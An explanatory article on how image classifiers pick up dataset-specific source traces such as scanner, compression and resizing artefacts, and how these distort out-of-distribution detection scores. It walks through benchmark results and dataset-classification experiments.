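# Overfitting to dataset-specific statistics, and what it does to out-of-distribution scores

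## What does it mean for a model to overfit to its dataset?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even an image that shows nothing on the list. Engineers therefore also compute an OOD score for each input and use it to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or send the input to a person. But every dataset has regularities unrelated to its classes, such as those that come from using one scanner, one file format, or one way of choosing what to photograph. A model can learn these along with the classes. Its OOD score may then change because the scanner changed, leading people to think they have found a new kind of object.

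*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, includes a pathology example of this effect, in which changing the scanner affected an OOD score far more than changing the tumour type. The researchers trained a neural network on small crops from stained tumour slides to distinguish dividing cells, cells that merely look as if they are dividing, and patches of neither. All the training slides showed one tumour type and came from one scanner. The researchers then tested 24 OOD scores. The best overall, MDSEns, almost perfectly separated the original scanner's crops from crops of the same tumour type from two other scanners, at 99.2% on a scale where 50% is guessing. It reached only 71.5% and 73.8% on two tumour types that were absent from training but imaged on the original scanner.

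The case is less clean than it looks from those numbers. MDSEns adds up measurements from several layers of the network, and its weights were fitted on validation data that included OOD examples. Of the seven new-tumour domains in the benchmark, five also differ from the training slides in scanner or staining, so the fit partly rewarded sensitivity to scanner differences. "New" here also means a new tumour type, but the three labels stay the same, so a dividing cell in an unfamiliar tumour is still labelled as a dividing cell.

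### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An input to a neural network passes through layers of units, each of which computes a number called its activation. The activations of a late layer, usually the one before the class outputs, form a vector known as the input's features. The last layer converts the features into one raw output per class, and the softmax function converts the raw outputs z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that sum to one:

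p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and raw outputs of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 into 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The largest probability in each list is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline among OOD scores. A low MSP is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, so an input with an MSP of 0.40 is considered more likely to be OOD than one with 0.84. Many other scores use the features instead, for instance by measuring how far an input's features are from those of the training examples.

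A score becomes a detector once someone fixes a threshold. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the rule for a score s and a threshold τ. The detector treats an input x as in-distribution (ID) if s(x) ≥ τ, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. ID data are drawn in the same way as the training set. Strictly, this means they have the same classes and the same source, where source covers the devices, sites, collection method and file processing. In the tumour experiment, ID data show the same tumour type and come from the same scanner. Many papers call data ID when only the classes match, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses.

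Where to put the threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is, so researchers usually compare scores with a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Combine and Conquer* (2024) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD example gets a more OOD-like score than a randomly chosen ID example.

Suppose four ID images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images have 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. Matching each ID image with each OOD image gives twelve pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the ID image has the higher MSP. The OOD image at 0.92 scores below two of the ID images, the one at 0.70 below three, and the one at 0.50 below all four. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. A score unrelated to whether an image is ID or OOD would order half the pairs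 correctly on average, so chance level is 50%.

AUROC can also fall below 50%, which means that the OOD examples look more familiar than the ID ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found this in a classifier of surgical instruments. When it assigned the label "grasper", its mean softmax probability was 79% on ID images and 94% on frames from another dataset, which showed robotic instruments it had never trained on.

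The other common measure is FPR95, the share of OOD examples that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID examples. Lower is better. *Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning* (2022) defines it this way. With only four ID images, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.60. At that threshold it also accepts two of the three OOD images, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. Gutbrod and colleagues take OOD examples as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" column measures something else and isn't comparable to FPR95 values from other papers.

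### Class content and source traces

None of these measures shows why two groups of scores differ. To find out, one has to split the input. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) models each image as a pair (S, N), where S is the semantic signal, meaning the objects and scenes in the picture, and N is the nuisance component, meaning everything else. Part of N varies from image to image within any collection, such as blur from a photographer's shaky hand. Another part depends on where the image came from. This part is the source trace, a measurable property that a source leaves in its examples and that does not define their class.

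Compression and a scanner's intensity scale both leave traces of an image's source, and so does resizing, though less obviously. Large image collections differ in the native resolution of their pictures, and Saleknia and Sabokrou found that shrinking every picture to a common size doesn't remove this difference, because interpolation leaves patterns that depend on the picture's original size.

In a semantic shift, the test examples belong to classes absent from training. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels do not. Yang and colleagues express covariate shift as a difference in P(x) between training and test while P(y|x) stays fixed, and semantic shift as training and test labels that do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays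 fixed. That definition is hard to reconcile with new classes, which bring new images with them, and the definition by labels is easier to apply.

Covariate shift includes more than a change of source. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol, preprocessing and patient group among a scan's covariates, and attributes shifts in them largely to differences between centres and cohorts.

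The line between semantic shift and covariate shift is not always sharp. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, so it is a semantic shift. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is only a covariate shift, an animal with an unusual shape. The medical benchmarks have a different problem. A patient's CT scan has the same diagnosis as their MRI scan, so formally only the covariates have changed, but the diagnosis rests partly on loss of brain tissue, which is harder to see in CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore grouped the CT scans with the OOD data. Whether a property counts as a source trace depends on the list of classes and on what someone needs to tell them apart.

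### Known and new classes, training source and new source

Each of the two kinds of change can be present or absent, so there are four kinds of test set. The table shows them with AUROCs from the tumour experiment, where "class" has to mean tumour type. Each AUROC compares one set with ID test crops.

| | Training source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| **Known classes** | ID test data. 50% by construction | Covariate shift alone. MDSEns: 98.6% and 99.8%. MSP: 51.7% and 55.0% |
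| **New classes** | Semantic shift alone. MDSEns: 71.5% and 73.8%. MSP: 60.2% and 53.7% | Both shifts. MDSEns: 99.0% to 99.7%. MSP: 51.8% to 58.9% |

The usual benchmark compares the top left cell with the bottom right. It measures how well a score distinguishes between test images from the training dataset and images from another dataset with different classes. Wang and colleagues point out that both shifts then happen at once, for example when researchers test a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs, against Places, a collection of scenes. In their experiment on small images, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle, reached an AUROC of 93.7% with MSP against SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The SVHN images differ from the CIFAR-10 images in their classes, and also in the cameras and cropping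 procedure used to produce them.

A score that depends only on S and a score that depends only on N could each reach 94% on such a benchmark, so the result can't distinguish them. Adding more foreign datasets of the same kind doesn't help, because each one differs in both its classes and its source. Testing on the two remaining cells does distinguish the two scores.

New classes from the training source are the easier case to test, because a model can be trained on some of a dataset's classes and tested on the rest. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of training on six of the handwritten digits in MNIST and testing on the other four. Here the score that depends only on N would drop to 50%. *SHELS* (2022) tests its method for detecting new classes both across and within datasets, and describes the tests within datasets as more challenging. They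 aren't always much harder. Wang and colleagues measured 91.8% for MSP on held-out classes of CIFAR-10, against an average of 93.4% over six other datasets. The comparison is rough, because holding out classes means training a different network on fewer of them, but it suggests that a difference in source may not explain every high benchmark score.

The same-class control, in the top right cell, is a test set of the training classes taken from a different source. A score that measures only class novelty should be near 50% on it. If the score depends on S alone, and the two sources have the same mix of classes and range of content, then the scores from both sources have the same distribution and neither group tends to score higher. Real sources seldom match that well, so a few points above 50% mean little. A result near 50% also isn't enough to show that a score works. In the table, MSP comes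 close to passing the control, but it responds weakly to everything, so it is also poor at detecting new tumour types.

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, ran a control of this kind with everyday objects. They trained on nine classes, including cups, umbrellas and bananas, from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. They then tested on pictures of the same nine classes from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by visually impaired people, excluding pictures with quality problems such as blur. The existing detectors in the comparison all scored above 50%, meaning they rated the VizWiz pictures as more OOD than COCO's own test pictures.

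The VizWiz pictures are a little harder to classify than the COCO ones, but that can't account for much of the detectors' tendency to rate them as more OOD-like. A separate classifier trained by the same group got 74.3% of the COCO test pictures right and 68.1% of the VizWiz ones. Suppose a score ranks every picture this classifier gets wrong as more OOD-like than every picture it gets right, and otherwise doesn't depend on which dataset a picture came from. Its AUROC on the control would be 50% plus half the difference in error rates, or about 53%. A detector that scores well above that is responding to something besides the classifier's mistakes.

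Researchers disagree about whether such a response is a fault. Kaur and colleagues call it a false alarm that limits the use of a working classifier. *Know Your Space* (2022), a paper on medical OOD detection, counts it as a success. It trains and validates detectors on tissue images from several hospitals and credits them for flagging images from another hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues also favor flagging such images, because medical training data are often too scarce to make a model robust to a new scanner, in which case it is at least useful to know that the scanner has changed. Both positions can be reasonable for different users, but a high figure on the same-class control is not evidence that a score can find new classes.

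### Why held-out examples do not catch it

A model with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, including mislabelled ones. It then does worse on held-out examples, which come from the same dataset but weren't used in training, than on the examples it trained on. Comparing the two scores is a routine and effective way to detect this ordinary kind of overfitting.

Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal whether a model relies on source traces, because the held-out examples carry them too. In the tumour experiment, the researchers randomly split 50 slides into 40 for training, five for validation and five for testing. On the test slides, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, was 81.9%. All 50 slides came from the same scanner. If the network had depended on how that scanner renders the purple of the stain, its F1 score would not have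 dropped, because the test slides had the same purple.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, make this argument about detectors fitted on OOD examples. Researchers normally validate such a detector on other images from the same OOD dataset. This catches a detector that memorised particular images, but not one that learned to recognise the dataset. Leaving the whole dataset out of the fitting exposes the second problem, and Lee and Kang also derive a formula that indicates, from the fitting data alone, which detectors will have it. They measured the fitted detector, not the underlying classifier, so their results don't establish that classifiers behave the same way, but the reasoning behind the check applies to classifiers too.

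A model that has learned the characteristics of its scanner is perhaps not overfitting in the textbook sense, since it generalises well to new slides from that scanner. Kaur and colleagues do say that detectors overfit to the training data, and the term makes sense given their notion of an intended distribution, which is the full range of inputs a classifier ought to handle. The training set covers only part of that range. In their example, a classifier of sitting and flying birds is trained on photographs that show the sitting birds in trees. A bird sitting on snow is outside the training data but within the intended distribution. A model that has tied sitting birds to foliage may fail on that bird, but testing it on more birds in trees would not reveal the problem.

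## How well can a model tell which dataset an example came from?

A model can depend on source traces only if it can detect them. Researchers test this directly with dataset classification, in which they pool images from several datasets, label each image with its dataset's name instead of its class, and train a model to predict that label. If every dataset were a random sample of the same visual world, the model would do no better than guessing on new images.

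Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve object and scene datasets and trained linear classifiers to identify each image's dataset from simple hand-designed features, such as a tiny thumbnail or counts of edge directions. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

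Part of that is expected, because some of the datasets contained city scenes and others single objects, and some contained professional photographs and others snapshots. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test on crops of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among the cars that were easiest to match to a dataset, Caltech-101's tended to appear in side view, ImageNet's were often racing cars, and LabelMe's were often partly hidden by small objects. A side view doesn't make something a car, so for a car classifier these patterns are traces of the source, as compression is.

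Torralba and Efros also trained a separate object recogniser on each of six datasets that label cars and people, then tested every recogniser on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when images that contain the object rank above images that don't. For cars, it averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

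That overall comparison is fair because each test set counts equally in both averages. The drop for a single training set is harder to interpret, since some test sets are much easier than others. The person recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet's test set but averaged 33.9% on the others, because two of them are easy. A better comparison fixes the test set and varies the training data. On ImageNet's car test, the recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while the other five averaged 29.4%. On LabelMe's car test, the gap was small, 34.0% against 28.5%. On PASCAL's, the recogniser trained on ImageNet scored slightly higher than the one trained on PASCAL.

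Torralba and Efros attribute the losses mostly to human choices. Teams look for different kinds of image and label them differently, so one team may use "grass" where another uses "lawn". Photographers also have habits, and Torralba and Efros noticed that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had their handles on the right. They also blamed the negative examples, the images labelled as not containing the object. To test this, they kept the cars from each dataset but drew the car-free examples from all six. Detection performance fell by 16% to 20% on three of the datasets and barely or not at all on the other three.

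### Bigger datasets, better classifiers

Over the next decade, datasets grew much larger, and their builders tried to make them more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether these changes had made datasets harder to tell apart. They trained a neural network to distinguish images from YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from the web archive Common Crawl), using a million training images and 10,000 held-out test images from each. The network named the right dataset for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

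Accuracy varied with the datasets being compared, but the model always did much better than the one-in-three rate expected by chance. Liu and He tried all twenty ways of choosing three datasets from a pool of six. Accuracy was highest, at 92.7%, for YFCC, CC and ImageNet. It was lowest, at 62.8%, for a trio that included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on Common Crawl and filter it in similar ways.

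Memorising the training images can't produce figures like these, since the test images are new. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC alone into three random parts and treated them as separate datasets. With up to 10,000 images per part and no random alterations to the images, the network learned every training label but scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level.

Perhaps their most telling comparison, in an appendix, is between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by following the collection procedure of ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. The two sets have the same classes, and their images look very much alike. A network trained on only 8,000 images from each set told them apart 81.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Differences in subject matter explain less here than they can between Flickr photographs and web advertisements, although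 careful replication can still leave small differences in which pictures people select.

People are bad at this task. Liu and He asked 20 researchers with a machine learning background to each sort 100 images into YFCC, CC and DataComp. The participants could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two got above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. A network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, compared with 27 million parameters in the standard network.

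The effect extends beyond photographs. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite similar results for brain scans. Classifiers can also identify the source of filtered web text (*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, 2024) and of conversations with chatbots (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026).

### Which information gives the dataset away

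High accuracy means that the datasets differ in some way a network can detect, but it doesn't identify the difference. Liu and He thought the network was using more than low-level signatures such as compression artefacts, and they tried to rule those out by damaging the images. For each kind of damage, they trained a new network on damaged images and tested it on images damaged in the same way. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.1% with heavy blur. It was still 68.4% when the images were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a size at which much of the content is hard to make out.

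They also found that a network trained only to name datasets learns something about objects, though not a great deal. They froze such a network and trained one new linear layer on top of it to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It reached 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, studied the same three datasets more systematically. They converted the images into several forms, each keeping one kind of information and discarding most of the rest, and trained a new classifier on each form. Their network reached 82.0% on the original images, slightly below Liu and He's because they trained it for less time. The table gives some of their results. Random guessing would again score 33.3%.

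| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Broad shapes and shading only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
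| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added up and divided among causes. An outdoor scene with a bright sky, for example, shows up in the map of object types, the depth estimate, the written description and the average colour, and a classifier can get most of its accuracy from any one of them.

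The written descriptions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content. A separate model wrote the paragraphs and a language model classified them, so patterns left by resizing the images probably didn't survive the conversion to text. The captioning model might mention blur, or make more mistakes on small images, but that seems unlikely to account for the 66.1% accuracy. A simpler classifier, given only a list of the ImageNet object types detected in each picture, reached 52.0%.

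Zeng and colleagues also found that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and more people doing things together, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. They suspect the product images are more common because DataComp was filtered to keep images resembling ImageNet's. YFCC's images are also darker on average, so a model can identify them fairly well from their mean colour.

The same experiments also offer evidence that low-level traces help identify the dataset. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into squares 16 pixels wide and shuffled the squares, accuracy stayed close to that on the originals. Squares that small rarely hold a whole object, but they do hold texture, sharpness and bits of edge.

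They read the small drop to 77.4% with the autoencoder as a sign that low-level differences matter less than content, but it isn't strong evidence. They reasoned that encoding an image into a compact code and rebuilding it would remove traces of compression and resolution. It may remove some, but this autoencoder reproduces images in considerable detail, and a blurry picture probably comes out blurry.

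### Native resolution as a source trace

Saleknia and Sabokrou think that this whole line of work rests on mistaking low-level traces for content. They argue that if naming the dataset required understanding the picture, the tiny 7,000-parameter network should not have beaten the researchers by 27 percentage points.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because average colour alone gives 48.5% in Zeng and colleagues' table, which is already above the human average. People may just be poor at tracking small statistical differences, in content or anything else. But the suspicion led Saleknia and Sabokrou to examine the original size of the images, which earlier experiments had treated as harmless.

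Liu and He pointed out that their network couldn't use differences in resolution directly because it received every image at 224 × 224 pixels. But an image's original size still shows in its texture after resizing, since enlarged images look smoother than shrunken ones.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs to tell images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, with accuracies of 84.2% to 86.5%. Most of the misclassified images had sizes common to more than one dataset, as expected if the networks relied on image size.

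A direct test of whether the networks respond to an image's original size used generated textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a size at which DataComp dominates, the trained networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, where CC is more common, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Random answers would have put about 333 in each dataset. This is good evidence that the networks respond to original size, but it can't show how much they rely on it when an image also has recognisable content.

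Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to remove the trace by shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, so that all of them went through the same enlargement. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68.4% and 71.6%. This large drop fits their explanation, but the shrinking also discards three quarters of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image, including real detail that might help to identify the subject. Accuracy of about 70% is also still twice the rate of guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that the procedure doesn't remove every artefact, so the remaining accuracy could come from content, leftover traces or both.

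Liu and He's results suggest that 70% isn't the upper limit either. They shrank images further, to 64 × 64, and still got 78.4% accuracy. They had a hundred times as many training images, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be wrong to attribute all the accuracy lost in the two-step procedure to resizing.

To try to isolate the trace, Saleknia and Sabokrou next shrank each image to 224 × 224, returned it to its original size, and subtracted the original from the result. This left only the detail that resizing destroyed. Networks trained on these residual images reached 88.5% to 89.4% accuracy, better than networks trained on the images themselves.

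They go too far in interpreting the residuals as only the distortions of resizing. Subtracting a smoothed copy of a picture from the original leaves its edges, so a residual image still contains outlines of people and furniture. Zeng and colleagues got 79.2% accuracy from fine detail and 73.2% from outlines. The strength of the residual also depends heavily on the picture's original size, since a large photograph loses far more detail than a small one when resized. That probably explains why the residuals gave better results than the ordinary images, but the procedure also makes the trace of original size stronger than it would be in normal use.

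Researchers also disagree about why more training data raises accuracy. Liu and He found that accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million, and took this as a sign that the network was learning general patterns in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that more images give the network a better estimate of each dataset's range of image sizes. But they also found that 2,000 images are enough to match CC's full distribution of sizes almost exactly, so the next 998,000 can add little to that estimate. A network might need many more examples to learn to infer size from texture than to learn which sizes are common, but they don't include that step in their explanation. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks, which had already been trained on ImageNet, needed only 10,000 images per dataset to pass 84%.

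### Does low clustering accuracy mean the content is the same?

Saleknia and Sabokrou instead avoid training on dataset names. They use DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels to produce similar features for different crops and resizings of the same picture. They reduce its features to 20 dimensions and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the images into three clusters. They match clusters to datasets only afterwards, choosing the pairing that gives the highest accuracy.

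This gives 46.95% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp. A linear probe, a single linear layer trained to predict the dataset name from the same DINOv2 features, reaches 66.91%. Fine-tuning the encoder's last stage raises this to 85.67%. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that most of the apparent difference between datasets disappears once the method can't use low-level cues.

The method can separate images by content when the content forms distinct groups. It recovers the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, or 96.4% with a larger version of DINOv2. The larger version makes no difference on the three web datasets. Among the web images that the method clusters correctly, those from CC mostly show people, clothing and indoor scenes, those from DataComp look commercial, and those from YFCC show landscapes and streets.

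But k-means finds the divisions that account for most of the variation in the features, so it can miss a real difference between datasets that a trained layer could easily use. Saleknia and Sabokrou demonstrated this with a control in which they copied DataComp images using a super-resolution model, which changes resolution but leaves the subject alone. A linear probe on DINOv2 features told originals from copies with 76.61% accuracy, while clustering reached 50.01%, about the same as guessing.

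Saleknia and Sabokrou count this in favour of clustering, because the difference it missed had nothing to do with content. That's reasonable for their purpose, but clustering may also miss differences that aren't low-level. The list of detected objects gave 52.0% and the written descriptions gave 66.1%, both higher than clustering's 46.95%, and neither contains resizing patterns. So the datasets differ in content by more than the clustering result suggests.

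The control also shows that DINOv2's features carry information about resolution, so the linear probe's 66.91% can't all be credited to content. Together, the experiments make it likely that a trained classifier could name the dataset from content alone perhaps 60% to 70% of the time, and that finer cues, including original resolution, account for much of the rise to about 85%. The two kinds of information overlap too much to be separated more exactly.

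Whether datasets differ mainly in resolution or in content, an OOD score could respond to differences that don't change the correct label. If Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that web datasets show much the same subjects, a score could still respond to the datasets' resolution traces. If content explains most of the difference, a car classifier would see side views from one source and racing cars from another, without any change in the correct label. The explanation does affect the remedy, because engineers can standardise how they resize images but can't reprocess a side view into a front view.

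### Naming datasets is a different task from naming classes

Every network that scored around 85% in these experiments was trained with dataset names as labels, so its training rewarded any difference that predicted them, however trivial. A classifier trained on ImageNet alone never sees an image from another source, and its training rewards only what helps to separate ImageNet classes. The 84.7% therefore measures how much information the pixels contain about their source. A model trained on classes might keep all of that information or discard most of it.

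Liu and He also tested an encoder that had not been trained to tell datasets apart. It had learned to fill in missing parts of ImageNet images, without labels, and had seen nothing from YFCC, CC or DataComp. They froze it and trained only a linear layer to name which of those three datasets an image came from, and this reached 76.2% accuracy. So features can carry a lot of information about the source even when they weren't trained to, and *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports traces of cameras and compression in encoders trained for other tasks. But training an encoder to fill in missing pixels encourages it to keep fine detail that a classifier may not need. The linear layer was also trained on dataset names, so it could pick out a direction in the features that an OOD score would ignore.

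Torralba and Efros's cross-dataset test used models trained to recognise object classes, and those models did much worse on cars from other datasets. But the test measured only how well they recognised objects, not OOD scores. A model that fails to recognise an unfamiliar car might give it either an unusual OOD score or an ordinary one.

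## Why does a model trained on classes keep traces of the source?

Networks trained only to classify images still keep some information about an image's source, and there are three plausible explanations. A trace of the source may occur more often in some classes than in others, so the network can learn it as a clue to the class. A trace may be the same in every training image, so nothing teaches the network to ignore changes in it. Or the network's filters may react to any change in the pixels without having learned anything about the trace.

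### What cameras and file processing leave in the pixels

Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, describe how each step between a camera's sensor and the finished file changes the noise in an image. At the sensor, the variance of the noise is A + Bu, where u is the true brightness and A and B are constants. Each sensor pixel records only red, green or blue, so the camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. The camera then rescales each colour so that grey objects look grey, and adjusts brightness to suit human vision. Cameras that carry out these steps differently leave different noise in pictures of the same scene.

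JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step size of 10, a strength of 13 becomes 10 and a strength of 4 becomes 0. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove more fine patterns and can make the block edges visible.

Cameras also sharpen their pictures. The common method, which *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes, blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original, and adds a multiple of the difference back. A row of pixels that crosses an edge might have the values 40, 40, 40, 100, 100, 100. If the blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, adding the full difference back changes the row to 40, 40, 20, 120, 100, 100, which leaves a dark line on one side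 of the edge and a bright line on the other. These overshoots are regular enough that a neural network can detect this kind of sharpening about 98% of the time, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024).

*Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) explains that resizing an image leaves a periodic pattern. For example, doubling the row 10, 20, 40 by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, in which every second pixel is the average of its neighbours. JPEG compression can leave a similar trace because its blocks are also periodic, and *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) notes that these blocks can confuse software that looks for resizing.

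Some traces identify a single device. Every sensor pixel responds slightly too strongly or too weakly to light, and this pattern of errors stays fixed for the life of the sensor. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) studied the pattern in 30 recent phones and found that phones of the same model share part of it, enough to make the standard score for matching a photograph to a phone unreliable. Subtracting the average score for other phones with the same model and software improved the matching. A classifier probably makes little use of the device's own pattern, because shrinking a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels averages over many sensor pixels. It is more likely to use traces left by compression, sharpening and resizing.

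### Reading the traces from a network's features

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features. Some had learned ImageNet's class labels. Others, such as CLIP, had learned to match pictures with captions, and a third group, including DINOv2, had learned from pictures alone. The researchers froze all 47 encoders and trained only linear classifiers on their features.

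To test for compression, each ImageNet picture was saved with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and the linear classifier was trained to name the setting. Because the choice was random, a picture's subject gave no clue to the setting. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It also passed 80% when naming the amount of sharpening or resizing, where guessing among three options would give 33.3%. Encoders trained on pictures alone generally did worst.

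Camera settings are harder to test because nobody can assign them at random after a photo is taken. Photographers tend to raise the sensor's sensitivity at night, so a linear classifier could appear to detect the sensitivity setting when it has only detected darkness. Ramos and colleagues collected about 356,000 Flickr photographs with their camera records and covered the central 95% of each one, which leaves too little to recognise objects. The linear classifiers predicted camera settings more accurately when less of the image was covered, so image content does reveal some of the settings. In the conference version, the researchers covered only 90% and claimed a wider gap on the camera labels between types of training.

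They also looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each uncovered photograph in feature space. With a CLIP encoder, about 70% of the neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or other) as the photograph, compared with about 54% with DINOv2. The share would be 50% if the two kinds were equally common and had no effect on the features. Part of CLIP's 70% may come from what the photographs show, since people photograph different things with phones.

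An ordinary classifier is the most relevant network for OOD scores. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to a standard image network, ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| What the linear classifier had to name | Options | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% |
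| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | 23.8% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% | 11.9% |

Each accuracy is about twice the guessing rate, so training on classes alone leaves source traces in the features. However, the JPEG accuracy is less than half that of the best caption-trained encoders.

### When traces help or harm class prediction

A linear classifier can extract information from a network that might not affect anything else the network does. To test this, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the most common class among the training images closest to it. In one version of the training set, images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other classes had a different setting. In the other version, only the wrong classes shared the test image's setting.

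If the features ignored compression, accuracy would be the same in both versions of the test. For many caption-trained encoders, it was far higher when the correct class had the same setting as the test image. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method barely mattered. Stojnić and colleagues found the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 much less sensitive, with a gap of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing.

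These arrangements are deliberately extreme. Each test image needs its own training set, prepared by someone who knows the right answer. Ramos and colleagues also tried a more natural case, in which all the training images had one setting and the test image had another. Accuracy was then usually only slightly lower than when every image had the same setting.

That small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that OOD scores are stable. If a new JPEG setting moves a test image away from every class by the same amount, the nearest class and the prediction stay the same, but the image is now further from all the training data. A score based on distance would change even though accuracy would not.

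The same group tested cameras with 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed one object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph (the query), an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. This was harder when the other pictures in the collection came from the same kind of camera as the query. At least one encoder fell below 85% in that case, though it was almost perfect when the other pictures came from the other kind of camera. Content can't explain much of this drop, because only the correct answer shows the same thing as the query. Instead, the camera's traces made pictures of different things look more alike to the encoder than they should.

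### Traces that go with a class

Stojnić and colleagues think networks keep these traces because the traces are useful in training. If pictures of some class tend to have low JPEG quality, low quality is evidence for that class, and it may be easier to learn than the object's shape. A cue that works on the training data but isn't part of what defines the class is called a shortcut.

To check whether ImageNet offers such shortcuts, they measured how closely JPEG settings go with classes, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

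V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

n is the number of images, and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. The sum runs over every combination of class and setting. O is the number of images with a given combination, and E is the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. V is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be.

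Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, with 60 of the cats and 40 of the dogs saved at high quality and the rest at low quality. If class and quality were unassociated, each of the four combinations would have 50 images. Each actual count differs from 50 by 10, so χ² is 4 × 100/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

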